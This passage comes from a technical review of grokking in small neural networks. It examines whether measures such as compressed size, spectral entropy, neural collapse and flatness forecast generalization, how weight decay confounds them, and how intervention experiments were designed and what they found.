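DeMoss and colleagues tracked the compressed description length of networks during grokking. They simplified each network by rounding its weights and replacing its matrices with low-rank approximations, then searched for the version that compressed to the smallest file while its training loss stayed within 1 of the original. On four arithmetic operations modulo 113, the file size peaked around memorization and fell as test accuracy rose, so the fall is a coincident signature of generalization. The peak precedes generalization by nearly the whole delay between memorization and generalization, but it gives no more warning than memorization itself, which is already visible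 in the training log.

An extra penalty probably caused part of the fall in this curve. It pushed the weight matrices of the networks in the main experiment towards low rank, which also makes them easier to compress. A flat curve may mean only that the compression is too crude. Rounding alone missed the rise and fall in networks trained with ordinary weight decay on addition and subtraction, and compressing the unsimplified weights gave an almost flat curve.

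The log-alignment ratio, or LAR, also changes on both sides of the grokking step. Shehper and Vaswani (2026), in *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio*, calculate it for the unembedding, the matrix that turns the network's final activations into scores for the possible answers:

LAR = 1 + ½ log_n(Σ p_i q_i)

Here n is the number of activations, p_i is direction i's share of the matrix's total squared singular values, and q_i is its share of the activations' total squared size. If both shares are spread evenly over the same k directions, the sum is 1/k and k = n^(2(1 − LAR)). With n = 128, an LAR of 0.5 corresponds to all 128 directions, 0.65 to about 30 and 0.72 to about 15.

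Shehper and Vaswani trained two-layer transformers on 12 tasks with five seeds each, and eight of the tasks grokked. The ratio started near 0.5, dipped briefly and then rose. It was lower at memorization than at grokking, and highest at the final checkpoint, 2,000 epochs later. The rise starts before grokking and continues after it, but three checkpoints are too few to tell where it is steepest.

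Shehper and Vaswani found on modular addition that the dip disappears when training uses small batches, so it is not a reliable sign of memorization. The conversion into a number of directions is also inaccurate at first. Its typical error, compared with a direct count of the directions that hold 95% of the activations' variance, was 25 directions at memorization, 9 at grokking and 3 at the end. The ratio also rose in the four tasks that never grokked, though it ended no higher than 0.65, so a rise does not guarantee generalization.

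### Timings across different experiments

The table lists the main timings by the feature that was timed. The rows for spectral entropy and the commutator defect repeat results from earlier sections for comparison.

| Measure | Setting | Feature dated | Timing relative to generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commutator defect (Xu) | SCAN, encoder–decoder transformer, 11 runs with an onset | First large rise | Before, by 800 to 112,000 steps |
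| Spectral entropy (Truong and colleagues) | Addition modulo 97, one-layer transformer, 10 runs | First fast fall | Before, by 1,020 steps on average |
| Neural tangent kernel (Zheng and colleagues) | Image classification | Departure from initial state | Well before |
| Neural collapse (Han and colleagues) | Modular arithmetic, two-layer transformer, 3 seeds | Start of fall | Before, during memorization |
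| Neural collapse (Han and colleagues) | Same runs | Steepest fall | Together |
| Relative flatness (Han and colleagues) | Same runs | Steepest fall | Together |
| Manifold capacity (Zheng and colleagues) | Image classification | Rapid rise | Together |
| Critical dimension (Chou and colleagues) | Three algorithmic tasks, perceptrons and transformers, 3 seeds | Share of fall complete before test accuracy rises | 5–50% on test examples, 20–80% on training examples |
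| Path concentration (Xu) | Dyck, two-layer transformer, seed 42 | Peak | Before by 2,300 steps, or together if grokking means first reaching 95% |
| Path concentration (Xu) | SCAN, encoder–decoder transformer | Peak | Not reached by grokking |
| Compressed size (DeMoss and colleagues) | Four operations modulo 113, one- and two-layer transformers, 6 seeds | Peak | Before, around memorization |
| Compressed size (DeMoss and colleagues) | Same runs | Fall | Together |
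| Log-alignment ratio (Shehper and Vaswani) | 8 tasks that grokked, two-layer transformer, 5 seeds | Rise between checkpoints | Starts before, continues after |
| Rank of weight matrices (Yunis and colleagues) | Modular addition, one-layer transformer | Onset of low rank | Together |
| Embedding rank (Truong) | Addition and multiplication modulo 59, perceptron, 6 seeds per norm setting | 90% of the fall that remains at grokking | After, by a median of 17,000 to 18,000 steps |

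Rows from different experiments can't be joined into a single timeline. Truong cites work by Tang and colleagues in which loops in the arrangement of the embedding vectors became prominent about 1,000 steps after test accuracy rose. The lag for rank was nearly 20,000 steps, which might mean that the loops form before the embedding compresses. Truong treats the idea that these are separate events as a hypothesis, because the two figures come from different tasks and networks and use different definitions of lag. The order of two measures is more certain when both come from the same runs, as with neural collapse and flatness, or the tangent kernel and manifold capacity.

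## Weight decay and other shared causes

Most of the measures timed so far come from networks trained with weight decay. Weight decay could affect both the measures and generalization, which could explain why some of the measures change before test accuracy rises. The learning rate, the share of data used for training and the initial size of the weights can also affect both.

### How training settings affect both dates

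If weight decay affected both the measure and the grokking step, the two would correlate across runs with different weight decay, even if neither affected the other. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) shows both effects in networks that learn two tasks at once. With weight decay (λ) between 0.2 and 0.3, the networks grok between about steps 28,000 and 45,000, and the curvature signal has a relative lead of 32% to 61%. With λ at 0.1, they grok at about step 98,000, and the lead is 70%.

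The learning rate is also a shared cause, partly because it changes the decay. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) notes that the PyTorch and JAX versions of AdamW multiply the weight decay coefficient λ by the learning rate, so changing the learning rate also changes how fast the weights shrink. If the learning rate changes along with another setting, this can reverse that setting's apparent effect. The paper varies the readout scale α, which multiplies the network's output. Networks with a larger α grok later when the learning rate is set to η₀/α², as in earlier work, but sooner when the learning rate is held fixed. Under the η₀/α² rule, doubling α cuts the learning rate to a quarter, which also reduces the decay per step.

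Training on a larger share of the data shortens the delay between memorization and generalization. According to Varma and colleagues' circuit-efficiency account, it also raises the weight norm of a memorizing solution, because storing more answers requires larger weights.

Larger initial weights produce both a higher norm and a longer delay before generalization. The classic evidence comes from *Omnigrok* (2022), which trained networks at a series of fixed norms by rescaling the weights after every step. Training loss was low at any norm above a certain level, but test loss was low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights therefore reaches a nearby memorizing solution first, and generalizes only after weight decay has brought its norm down to that range.

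### Why the delay scales with 1/(ηλ)

Once a network has memorized its training data, the training error pushes on the weights only weakly. If it did not push at all, AdamW would multiply every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. The squared norm V would shrink by the square of that factor, which is about 1 − 2ηλ. After n steps it would be

V(n) = V_mem · e^(−2ηλn)

where V_mem is the squared norm at memorization. Solving for the step at which V reaches the threshold V* gives the first-passage formula without its correction for AdamW:

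T_grok − T_mem ≈ log(V_mem / V*) / (2ηλ)

With η = 0.001 and a tenfold fall in V, the delay is 1,151 steps at λ = 1 and 11,513 steps at λ = 0.1. The starting norm matters much less because the delay depends on its logarithm. Doubling V_mem adds only 347 steps at λ = 1.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, tested this scaling on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 97 from half of the questions. They trained ten seeds at each value of λ, with η = 0.001. The last column of the table gives their norm-adjusted times converted back into steps.

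| λ | V at memorization | V after grokking | Mean T_grok | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 12,700 | 12,100 |
| 0.3 | 10,272 | 970 | 4,900 | 4,200 |
| 0.5 | 6,225 | 568 | 3,150 | 2,150 |
| 1.0 | 2,648 | 266 | 2,100 | 1,000 |

Raising weight decay (λ) tenfold reduced T_grok only sixfold, because T_grok includes the memorization step, which rose from about 600 to about 1,100 as stronger decay slowed memorization. The delay between memorization and grokking fell about twelvefold. The team attributes the smaller fall in T_grok to the norm ratio, but that would reduce the expected fall in the delay from tenfold to 8.5-fold.

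The scaling holds only in a middle range of λ. None of the runs at λ = 0.01 grokked within 15,000 steps, but the law predicts grokking at around step 120,000, so those runs were too short to test it. At λ = 2, only three of ten seeds grokked, at step 43,667 on average, and at λ = 5 none did. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports a similar pattern for networks of about 12,000 parameters trained on addition modulo 10, where the share that grokked rose from 20% without decay to 27% at λ = 0.01 and 90% at 0.1, then fell to zero at 1.0.

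The useful range of λ also depends on the network and the optimizer. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, the best λ was 5 for a transformer trained with AdamW and 0.001 for a multilayer perceptron trained with SGD. Doubling the perceptron's λ to 0.002 stopped it from even memorizing the training data. Grouping runs from different architectures by λ therefore makes little sense.

The learning-rate results in the delay-law paper fit less well. Cutting η by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001, delayed grokking by a factor of 119, from step 840 to about step 100,000. Truong and colleagues fitted a straight line to T_grok against 1/η and report an R² of 0.92. At η = 0.001, that line predicts grokking at about step −70, but the networks grokked at step 1,760 on average. In their later first-passage paper, Truong and colleagues found a delay almost exactly proportional to 1/η, with an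 exponent of 1.02.

Estimates of how fast the norm shrinks differ even more. Weight decay alone shrinks a squared norm at a rate of 2ηλ. The delay-law paper finds that V falls at 1.41ηλ, about 30% slower, yet concludes that AdamW amplifies weight decay by 41%. The first-passage paper uses the correct 2ηλ baseline and finds a rate of about 0.48ηλ. Much of the gap between 1.41 and 0.48 probably comes from the fits. The earlier fit allows V to level off above zero, while the later one fits a straight line to log V, even though log V flattens as V approaches its floor. A third fit, in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026), gives an effective decay rate 8 to 19 times the nominal one. The 1/(ηλ) form may carry over to new experiments, but its constant has to be measured for each one.

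These uncertainties affect forecasts. The delay-law formula had an average error of 34.6% across 60 seeds with identical settings, and it overestimated the delay in 57 of them. The delays had a standard deviation of about 19% of their mean, so predicting the average delay for every run would have given an error of roughly 15%. The first-passage formula did better, with an error of 17.7% on new learning rates and weight decays. Its error rose to 23.3% on 46 runs that included another architecture and other moduli, and to 67% for addition modulo 53.

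### Momentum as another shared driver

*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives a correction for momentum, in which each update carries over a fraction β of the previous one. The exact results are for a linear model with squared loss. There, some directions in weight space don't affect the model's outputs on the training data, so only weight decay acts on the weights along them.

Suppose the decay enters as a penalty added to the training loss. Momentum then repeats each push at strengths β, β² and so on, and the pushes add up to 1/(1 − β) times the original. The number of steps needed to shrink the relevant weights is

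steps ≈ (1 − β)/(ηλ) · log(starting size / target size)

With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and the common value β = 0.9, these weights halve in about 690 steps instead of 6,930. In a test on modular addition, Kim found that the delay scaled as predicted, with a slope of 1.01 on logarithmic axes.

If the optimizer shrinks the weights directly instead, the decay bypasses momentum and the factor of 1 − β drops out. AdamW works this way, though Kim's theorems don't cover adaptive optimizers. Two runs with the same η and λ can therefore grok at very different steps if one applies decay through the loss and the other applies it directly.

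### An indicator with no information about the task

The sweep over λ makes it possible to test a dummy indicator against real grokking steps. Take the disconnected block of weights described earlier, and raise a flag when its squared norm has halved. That happens after

ln 2 / (2ηλ) steps

| λ | Flag | Mean T_grok | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,466 | 12,700 | 9,234 |
| 0.3 | 1,155 | 4,900 | 3,745 |
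| 0.5 | 693 | 3,150 | 2,457 |
| 1.0 | 347 | 2,100 | 1,753 |

The flag comes before the average grokking step at every λ and ranks the four settings in the correct order. Multiplying its step by 3.4 and adding 880 gives each average to within about 100 steps. The flag's step is proportional to 1/λ, which Truong and colleagues report accounts for 97% of the variance in T_grok across individual runs, so the flag's step accounts for the same share. But the block would halve at the same steps if the network were learning multiplication, or random answers that it could never generalize from.

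Real measures can contain a good deal of this dummy. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) reports that, under weight decay, the ordinary weight norm usually starts to fall before test accuracy rises quickly. Kim's linear model contains an even closer counterpart to the dummy. Some directions in its weights affect answers to new questions but not the training answers, while others affect no answers at all. Weights shrink at the same rate along both kinds, but only shrinkage along the first can improve generalization. A norm summed over all these directions can't separate the useful shrinkage from the rest.

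Rank and spectral entropy don't depend on the overall scale of the weights, but weight decay can still change them. Suppose 90% of the variance starts in directions that only decay acts on, while the rest stays constant. The decaying part falls to half of the total after ln 9/(2ηλ) steps, which is 10,986, 3,662, 2,197 and 1,099 steps for the four values of λ. Entropy would fall on that schedule, and the decaying part would reach half of the total before the average grokking step at each λ.

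### Correlations that disappear within a setting

The dummy can't rank seeds that share a value of λ, yet it correlates strongly with T_grok in the pooled runs. A standard identity for covariance shows how. For a measure M and grokking step T,

Cov(M, T) = average of Cov(M, T) within settings + Cov(setting means of M, setting means of T)

For the dummy, the first term is exactly zero, so the whole correlation comes from the second. A measure can help forecast individual runs only if its first term is nonzero.

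The norm at memorization shows the same pattern in real data. Across the four settings of the sweep, a higher norm always goes with later grokking. The delay-law paper also lists ten separate seeds at λ = 1. Among those, the rank correlation between the norm and T_grok is −0.35, which has the opposite sign and is well within chance for ten runs.

The delay law's forecasts have the same problem. The predicted and measured delays correlate at 0.91 across 49 runs with seven moduli from 53 to 127, but at 0.02 across the ten seeds with the modulus fixed at 97. A larger modulus means a larger training set, and in these experiments the runs with larger moduli tended to memorize later, have a lower norm at that step and have a shorter delay. Most of the pooled correlation therefore probably comes from differences between moduli.

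However, ten seeds are a weak test of a correlation, and the squared norm varied little among nine of them, from 3,825 to 3,944. Those nine still had delays ranging from 800 to 1,400 steps, so something other than this norm must account for most of the difference.

Comparing seeds within one setting is the simplest way to deal with a shared cause, but its main drawback is that it requires many runs. With ten seeds, a correlation must exceed 0.63 to reach conventional significance. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 requires about 85 seeds. The comparison also doesn't control for other differences between seeds. For example, a favorable initialization might make both the measure change and grokking happen sooner, even if the measure doesn't cause grokking.

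### Stopping weight decay or freezing the norm

In the first-passage paper, Truong and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 97 with λ = 1 and intervened as soon as training accuracy reached 99%. They set weight decay to zero in three runs, and in three others they left it on but rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at its value at memorization. None of these six runs grokked within 30,000 steps, while all three untouched runs grokked between about steps 2,000 and 4,000. If the interventions had no effect, the chance that all three successes would fall in the untouched group would be 1 in 84.

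This is good evidence that weight decay, or something it changes, controls when these networks generalize, but it does not show that a measure correlated with weight decay has any effect. The dummy passes the same test. These networks memorize at about step 200 and the block would halve at step 347, so switching off decay at memorization would prevent both the flag and grokking. Testing whether the block matters would require changing the block without changing weight decay.

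The experiment also leaves open which effect of weight decay is needed for grokking. In runs that grokked, the weights had turned about 47° from their direction at memorization by the time of the transition, while in the runs with a frozen norm they stopped near 12°. AdamW's updates are roughly the same size regardless of the size of the weights, so they turn large weights through smaller angles. This may be why freezing the norm also limited the turning.

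Three further runs suggest that a smaller norm alone is not enough to make grokking come sooner. Truong and colleagues multiplied all the weights by 0.9 at memorization, which cuts the squared norm by 19% without changing the direction of the weight vector. With their calibrated constants, the delay law predicts that grokking should come about 420 steps sooner. The median change was a delay of 80 steps, with a 95% interval from 353 steps sooner to 419 steps later. The prediction falls just outside that interval, but three runs are too few to settle the matter.

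### Matching on norm and adjusting for settings

A researcher who suspects that a measure only tracks the weight norm can compare runs or checkpoints with equal norms. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) gives some support for this approach. At λ = 3, the step at which networks grokked varied sevenfold across a tenfold range of learning rates, but they grokked at nearly the same norm (48.9, 48.7 and 49.1). Equal norms therefore indicate roughly equal progress toward grokking among these runs.

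However, the critical norm falls as weight decay increases, from about 63 at λ = 0.3 to 55 at λ = 1 and 49 at λ = 3. At a norm of 60, a network with λ = 0.3 has probably grokked already, while one with λ = 1 still has to shrink to 55. Matching checkpoints by norm across values of λ would therefore pair a network that has generalized with one that has not, and the measure could seem informative simply because it differs between them. The critical norm also rises with task size, from 42 for modulo 29 to 67 for modulo 97.

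If forming the generalizing circuit lowers the norm, matching on norm would also hide part of what a measure of that circuit can predict. An experiment can avoid some of these problems by controlling the norm during training, as in the spectral-entropy experiment that kept entropy high.

Another remedy is to adjust statistically for the training settings, as work on complexity measures did before research on grokking began. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues compared dozens of measures across thousands of image classifiers, scoring them partly by comparing classifiers that differed in only one hyperparameter. In 2020, Dziugaite and colleagues objected that averaging over many settings can hide those in which a measure fails, and argued for judging measures by their worst cases.

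*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies a similar adjustment to grokking. It measures timescales for memorizing and generalizing, and uses the model size at which they become equal to forecast the smallest size that groks. Across 19 combinations of prime modulus and weight decay, adding this forecast to a regression on those two variables did not significantly improve its prediction of the observed size (p = 0.504).

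At λ = 0.3, the same forecast ranked all six primes perfectly, but the prime still varies and may affect both the forecast and the outcome. With only 19 combinations, the regression could also have missed a modest improvement.

A regression that adjusts for weight decay by assuming grokking always comes sooner as λ rises would fit the sweep from 0.1 to 1 but fail at 2, where most runs did not grok. Treating each value of λ as a separate category avoids this problem but requires several seeds per value.

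### Does the measure account for the whole effect of weight decay?

If weight decay affected grokking only through a certain measure, adding λ would not improve a forecast that already used that measure. A researcher can check this by predicting T_grok from the measure alone, then from the measure and λ together. If λ improves the prediction, the measure either captures only part of weight decay's effect or is too noisy to capture all of it.

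The total weight norm appears to fail this test. If λ acted only by reducing the norm, networks would grok at the same norm for every λ, but the critical norm moves from 49 to 63. A fixed critical norm would at best explain how the delay varies within one setting.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it. The dummy's halving step is proportional to 1/λ, so it determines λ, and adding λ to the forecast can't improve it. The dummy therefore accounts statistically for the whole effect of weight decay without causing any of it. Failing the test can count against a causal claim, but a measure that passes still has to predict differences between seeds and be tested by direct intervention.

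### Controls without weight decay

Papers on grokking often compare runs that grok under weight decay with control runs at λ = 0 that don't. Removing weight decay also changes many other properties of the run. Without pressure to shrink unused weights, the memorizing solution can stay large. In the sweep by Truong and colleagues, the squared norm ended slightly above its value at memorization even at λ = 0.001. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, the most negative curvature of the loss surface was about −15 to −17 for λ between 0.1 and 0.3, and about −50 without decay.

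Any measure that responds to one of these changes will separate the two groups. The dummy separates them perfectly because its norm halves in all runs with weight decay and no others. This may also explain why total norm separated grokking from non-grokking runs almost perfectly in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, whose experiments covered several weight-decay settings.

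A better control keeps λ fixed at a value where only some seeds grok. In the delay-law experiments, for example, three of ten seeds grokked at λ = 2, so differences in λ could not explain why a measure separated those three from the other seven. But networks that grok after 40,000 steps under very strong decay may not resemble the standard run.

Runs that grok without weight decay show which relationships depend on it. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks trained without weight decay grokked on addition and subtraction while their norm kept rising. Chou and colleagues cite similar findings on modular addition and handwritten digits, and conclude that a falling norm is neither necessary for grokking nor a universal sign of it. The six frozen runs therefore show only that grokking did not happen within 30,000 steps in that setting.

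Penalties other than weight decay can also drive grokking. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) produced it with an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes individual weights towards zero, and with a nuclear-norm penalty, which pushes matrices towards low rank. Under a nuclear-norm penalty, a fall in rank before generalization would be weak evidence for rank as an indicator, because the penalty itself pushes rank down.

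### Separating a measure from the weight norm

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics* also includes a control meant to show that its alarm signal, the linear model's error (the residual), is more than a stand-in for the norm. In runs with λ = 1, the researchers added 1% random noise to the weights at different points in training and measured how far accuracy strayed over the next 1,000 steps. It strayed by an average of 11.4 percentage points when the residual was high and 3.0 when it was low, a ratio of 3.82.

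*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics* then relabelled the same runs by total norm. Accuracy deviated by 4.6 points when the norm was high and by 11.2 when it was low, a ratio of 0.41. This order is the reverse of the earlier one, which suggests that the residual is not merely a proxy for the norm.

The reversal is weak evidence for that conclusion. According to the paper, the residual and the norm move in opposite directions over time in these runs, so periods with a high residual tend to have a low norm. If the residual were simply the norm inverted, the order would also reverse, and the norm's ratio would be 1/3.82, or 0.26, not far from the observed 0.41. The residual may still add information, because a high residual picked out fragile periods by a factor of 3.8, compared with 2.4 for a low norm. A clearer test would compare periods with equal norms and different residuals.

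The same question applies to the local learning coefficient, which comes from singular learning theory, a Bayesian account of learning. The coefficient measures how degenerate the loss surface is around a network's weights. A lower value means the weights can change more freely without raising the loss, which counts as a simpler solution in this theory. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) derive exact values for a simple kind of network on modular arithmetic, and describe grokking as a transition between competing solutions with near-zero training loss.

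In one small grokking network, the coefficient closely followed test loss even though the estimate used only training data, so it might serve as an indicator without a test set. In reruns with nearly the same settings, the ordinary weight norm followed test loss in much the same way. The norm takes far less compute, so the coefficient has no clear advantage as an indicator in this setting.

There is no general reason for the two to agree. Singular learning theory compares regions of weight space by their free energy, which for n training examples is approximately

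free energy ≈ n · loss + coefficient · log n + constant

With a Gaussian prior, which favours small weights, the norm enters only through the constant. The coefficient and the norm can also move in opposite directions. In a transformer trained to do linear regression from examples in its input, the coefficient fell during some later stages of training while the norm rose. In modular addition, the simpler solution may just happen to have smaller weights. Runs that grok without weight decay could help separate the two, because their norm rises. If the coefficient still fell before test loss did, it would provide information that a falling norm could not.

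## Experiments that change the measure directly

A regression can adjust for weight decay, but it can't show what would happen if the measure changed and weight decay did not. That takes an intervention, an experiment that raises or lowers the measure while keeping other influences as fixed as possible. For example, a researcher could halve the disconnected block of weights at step 100 and see no change in the grokking step, which would rule out the block as a cause.

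Real measures are harder to isolate, because nobody can raise the entropy of a network's activations without also changing how the network learns.

### What a convincing experiment needs

The researcher has to log the measure in both the altered and unaltered runs to show that it changed. If it didn't change, the experiment provides no evidence about the measure, whether or not the grokking step shifts.

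An experiment that changes a measure directly needs a sham control, which disturbs training by the same amount but leaves the measure alone. For example, if the intervention pushes the weights in a chosen direction, the sham can push them equally far in a random one. The weight norm, learning rate, weight decay and training loss should follow the same course in both groups. Intervening only after memorization also helps, because otherwise a delay in grokking might just reflect a delay in memorization.

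Almost any disruption to training slows learning, so changing a measure can delay generalization even if the measure itself has no effect on it. A speed-up is stronger evidence that the measure matters. The best evidence would be that moving the measure one way delays generalization, moving it the other way speeds it up, and both effects grow with the strength of the intervention.

The step at which a model groks varies a lot between seeds, so comparisons between small groups of runs miss real effects. Detecting a shift of half a standard deviation with 80% probability takes about 64 runs in each group.

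The researcher should also predict how far the grokking step will move. Spectral entropy falls by about 0.012 per thousand steps in the standard run. If networks grok at a fixed entropy, keeping entropy 0.03 above its usual course should delay grokking by about 2,500 steps. A delay of 200 or 20,000 steps would suggest that something else caused it.

### Loosening clusters and sharpening solutions

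Han and colleagues changed each of their two measures by subtracting it from the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy − c · NCC

loss = cross-entropy − c · κ

Cross-entropy is the ordinary training loss, NCC measures neural collapse, and κ is relative flatness. Training lowers the total loss, so subtracting a measure from it pushes that measure up, and c sets how strongly. A higher NCC means looser clusters, and a higher κ means a sharper solution.

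With the NCC term at c = 0.001 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, NCC dipped briefly and then rose for the rest of training. The angles between the class averages also drifted away from the even spacing that neural collapse produces. Accuracy on new images was the same as without the term, and relative flatness hardly changed. This is good evidence that these networks can generalize without neural collapse.

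However, only one strength of the term gave a clean test. With c = 0.01, training became unstable, and accuracy fell to the level of guessing around epoch 70 (the 70th pass through the training data). Below 0.001, the term did almost nothing. Han and colleagues also trained a network better suited to small images on randomly cropped and flipped copies. It reached 94% accuracy instead of 78%, but the term no longer raised NCC. So a network can reach 78% without collapse, but whether one can reach 94% without it remains open. The experiment also doesn't test the timing of grokking, because these networks generalize without a long delay.

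The flatness term did much more harm. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with it still fitted nearly all the training images but classified only about 60% of new ones correctly, compared with 78% without it. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 43% to about 38%. Two small language models that classified the sentiment of sentences lost 6 to 8 percentage points of accuracy.

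When Han and colleagues removed the term partway through training, accuracy recovered to about its normal level, whereas it never recovered if the term stayed in place throughout. During the recovery, κ fell from 2,210 to 1.9 on CIFAR-10 and from 22,213 to 313 on ImageNet-100. They compare this late rise in accuracy to grokking, but they set the length of the delay by choosing when to remove the term.

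When the researchers removed the flatness term on CIFAR-10, they also raised the learning rate tenfold, began lowering it on a schedule, introduced weight decay and stopped normalizing the activations that enter the last layer. Some of these changes could improve generalization by themselves. The paper reports no comparison run that made these changes but kept the flatness term, and the removal runs used a single seed.

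### Sharpness or lack of confidence

The flatness term also works against the training loss. To save computation, Han and colleagues replaced κ with an upper bound, which for one training example is

κ = ‖W‖² · (1 − Σ p_c²) · ‖φ‖²

Here W is the last layer's weight matrix, φ is the vector of activations entering it, and p_c is the probability the network gives to class c. The middle factor is 0 when the network gives one class a probability of 1, and largest when it gives every class the same probability. Training on cross-entropy raises the probability of the correct class, while the flatness term favors large weights and probabilities spread across classes.

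To keep the weights from growing without limit, they fixed the length of φ at 1 and capped the size of W, at 50 on CIFAR-10. With ten classes, κ then can't exceed 50² × 0.9 = 2,250, and the reported 2,210 is 98% of that. On ImageNet-100 the cap was 150, which gives a ceiling of 22,275, and the reported value is 99.7% of it. The networks were therefore probably close to maximum doubt about their own training images, even though their first choice was nearly always right. (The penalty softens the probabilities before measuring doubt, so the networks' actual outputs would have been somewhat more confident.)

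The loss of accuracy might therefore come from low confidence or large last-layer weights, and the experiment can't separate their effects from those of sharpness. The same connection helps explain why neural collapse and flatness usually appear together. Han and colleagues prove that under idealized conditions complete collapse leads to flatness, because scaling up the last layer of a network with perfectly clustered activations can keep increasing its confidence.

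Results at other settings are evidence against flatness being strictly necessary. With c = 0.001, the CIFAR-10 solution stayed sharp, but accuracy was only slightly below 78%. With the weight cap lowered to 20, κ was still high and accuracy was about 75%. Raising the cap to 50 and then 100 cut accuracy to about 60% and 50%, so greater sharpness was associated with worse generalization at the main strength. Sharpness, or something that comes with it, seems to harm generalization gradually as it increases.

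Han and colleagues note that pushing models towards flatter solutions does not improve generalization much, and that it is unclear how far their artificial delays share a mechanism with ordinary grokking. Even so, these are the best experiments so far on whether flatness matters, and they suggest that it is a cause of generalization. In the grokking runs on arithmetic, flatness appeared only together with generalization, so even if it is a cause, it may not predict generalization in advance.

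### Mixing activations to keep entropy up

Truong and colleagues tried to keep spectral entropy from falling by changing the activations just before the output layer. At every training step, they replaced the activations z_i for question i with

0.9 z_i + 0.1 z_j

where z_j comes from another question in the same batch. All ten runs grokked, at step 19,420 on average, compared with 14,360 without mixing. In a further group, the team also rescaled the weights to follow the norm of the untouched runs, and 28 of 30 runs grokked, at step 22,664 on average. The paper reports delays of 5,020 and 8,304 steps, although the averages for the two ten-run groups differ by 5,060.

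The p-value of 0.044 for the shorter delay comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.09. The comparison had 10 runs per group, but reliably detecting an effect of the size observed, 0.70 standard deviations, takes about 34. The result with matched norms is much stronger statistically (p = 0.00005). It is fairly safe to conclude that mixing delays grokking, but less clear that it does so through entropy.

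Mixing has almost no direct effect on entropy. If the two questions are unrelated, mixing multiplies the variance of the activations along every direction by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The share of variance in each direction therefore stays the same on average, and the normalized entropy depends only on those shares. Any change in entropy must come from how the network learns under mixing.

Mixing changes the training loss directly. Suppose the network gives the correct answer a score of 10 and the other 96 answers a score of 0, for a loss of 0.0044. If the output layer is linear, mixing lowers the correct answer's score to 9 and raises the score of the other question's answer to 1. The loss rises to 0.0120, nearly three times as much, so the network needs larger scores to reach the same loss. This could also explain why matching the norm added more than 3,200 further steps to the delay, since it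 would limit how far the network could enlarge its weights to compensate. A run with matched norms and no mixing would show how much of the extra delay comes from the rescaling.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of what happened to entropy. According to a figure caption, mixing kept it from falling below the threshold of 0.609. If that is true of the individual runs, all ten in the basic condition grokked without crossing the threshold, so crossing it can't be necessary for grokking. Elsewhere, the paper attributes the two failures in the norm-matched group to not crossing the threshold in time, which implies that the other 28 runs did cross it. In that case, mixing delayed the fall in entropy but didn't prevent it. Each run's entropy at the grokking step would show which account is right.

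Truong and colleagues call their evidence "interventional" rather than "causal", and list side effects that they did not control, including changes to the gradients, to AdamW's running averages and to the attention layer. They also point out that the mixing intervention delayed grokking but did not eliminate it, which suggests that other mechanisms contribute. Low entropy alone isn't enough for generalization, since their multilayer perceptrons reached it without generalizing.

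The experiment tested only one intervention strength and one direction of change. A simple control would add random noise of the same size as the borrowed activations. Another would borrow activations only from questions with the same answer, which would blend them just as much but add less misleading information. If either control delayed grokking as much as the original intervention while entropy fell on its usual schedule, entropy would not explain the delay.

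### Boosting and suppressing the curvature signal

In experiments on Dyck and SCAN, Xu tried both raising and lowering the measure. Xu first trained ordinary networks and found the main directions in which their weights moved, which define a learned subspace. Xu then retrained the networks from the same starting weights under five conditions. The table gives approximate grokking steps where Xu reports them.

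| Condition | Change to training | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 3,200 | 9,500–17,500 | 2,900 |
| Kick | A large push along the direction of the commutator defect | No effect | Did not grok | 1,500 |
| Noise | Repeated noise at right angles to the gradient | No effect | 8,500 | About 40% sooner |
| Projection | Removal of the gradient outside the learned subspace | Did not grok | 28,500 | 4,500 |
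| Penalty | A cost on the gradient outside the learned subspace | Did not grok | Did not grok | Delayed |

Boosting the defect had no effect on modular arithmetic, sped up grokking on Dyck, and had opposite effects on SCAN depending on the method. Xu suggests that the tasks differ in how easily a network can reach the generalizing solution. On this account, modular arithmetic needs a precise circuit that boosting the defect can't supply, while counting brackets for Dyck is simpler. This is possible, but the experiments also differ between tasks.

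The modular-arithmetic experiment in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* has the best control of these experiments. Starting at step 500, Xu repeatedly pushed the weights by 50 to 500 times the length of an ordinary gradient step and compared these pushes with equally large ones in random directions. All 27 runs generalized at about the same time. Xu concluded that the defect is a signature of the transition and not a cause that one can manipulate directly.

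On SCAN and Dyck, the kick happened only once, and none of the five conditions is a random kick of the same size. Any sudden change to the weights might therefore have produced the faster grokking on Dyck. Xu plots the defect under each condition but gives no figures for how much it changed, so it is hard to relate the size of that change to the shift in the grokking step.

Xu's SCAN figures don't match their stated baseline. Xu reports that noise made grokking 32% faster than in the fastest baseline seed and that projection made it 2.3 times slower. But that seed grokked at about step 9,500, which would make the noise run only 11% faster and the projection run 3 times slower. Both published figures fit a baseline near step 12,500.

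The added noise may not have sped up grokking by even 11%. That run grokked only 1,000 steps before the fastest of the three baseline seeds, which is a small difference given that the seeds ranged from 9,500 to 17,500 steps. Elsewhere in the same paper, SCAN networks trained at the same learning rate without any intervention grokked between steps 6,500 and 7,200, sooner than the run with added noise. Projection delayed grokking to step 28,500, well outside both ranges.

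### Would removing gradient components slow any learning?

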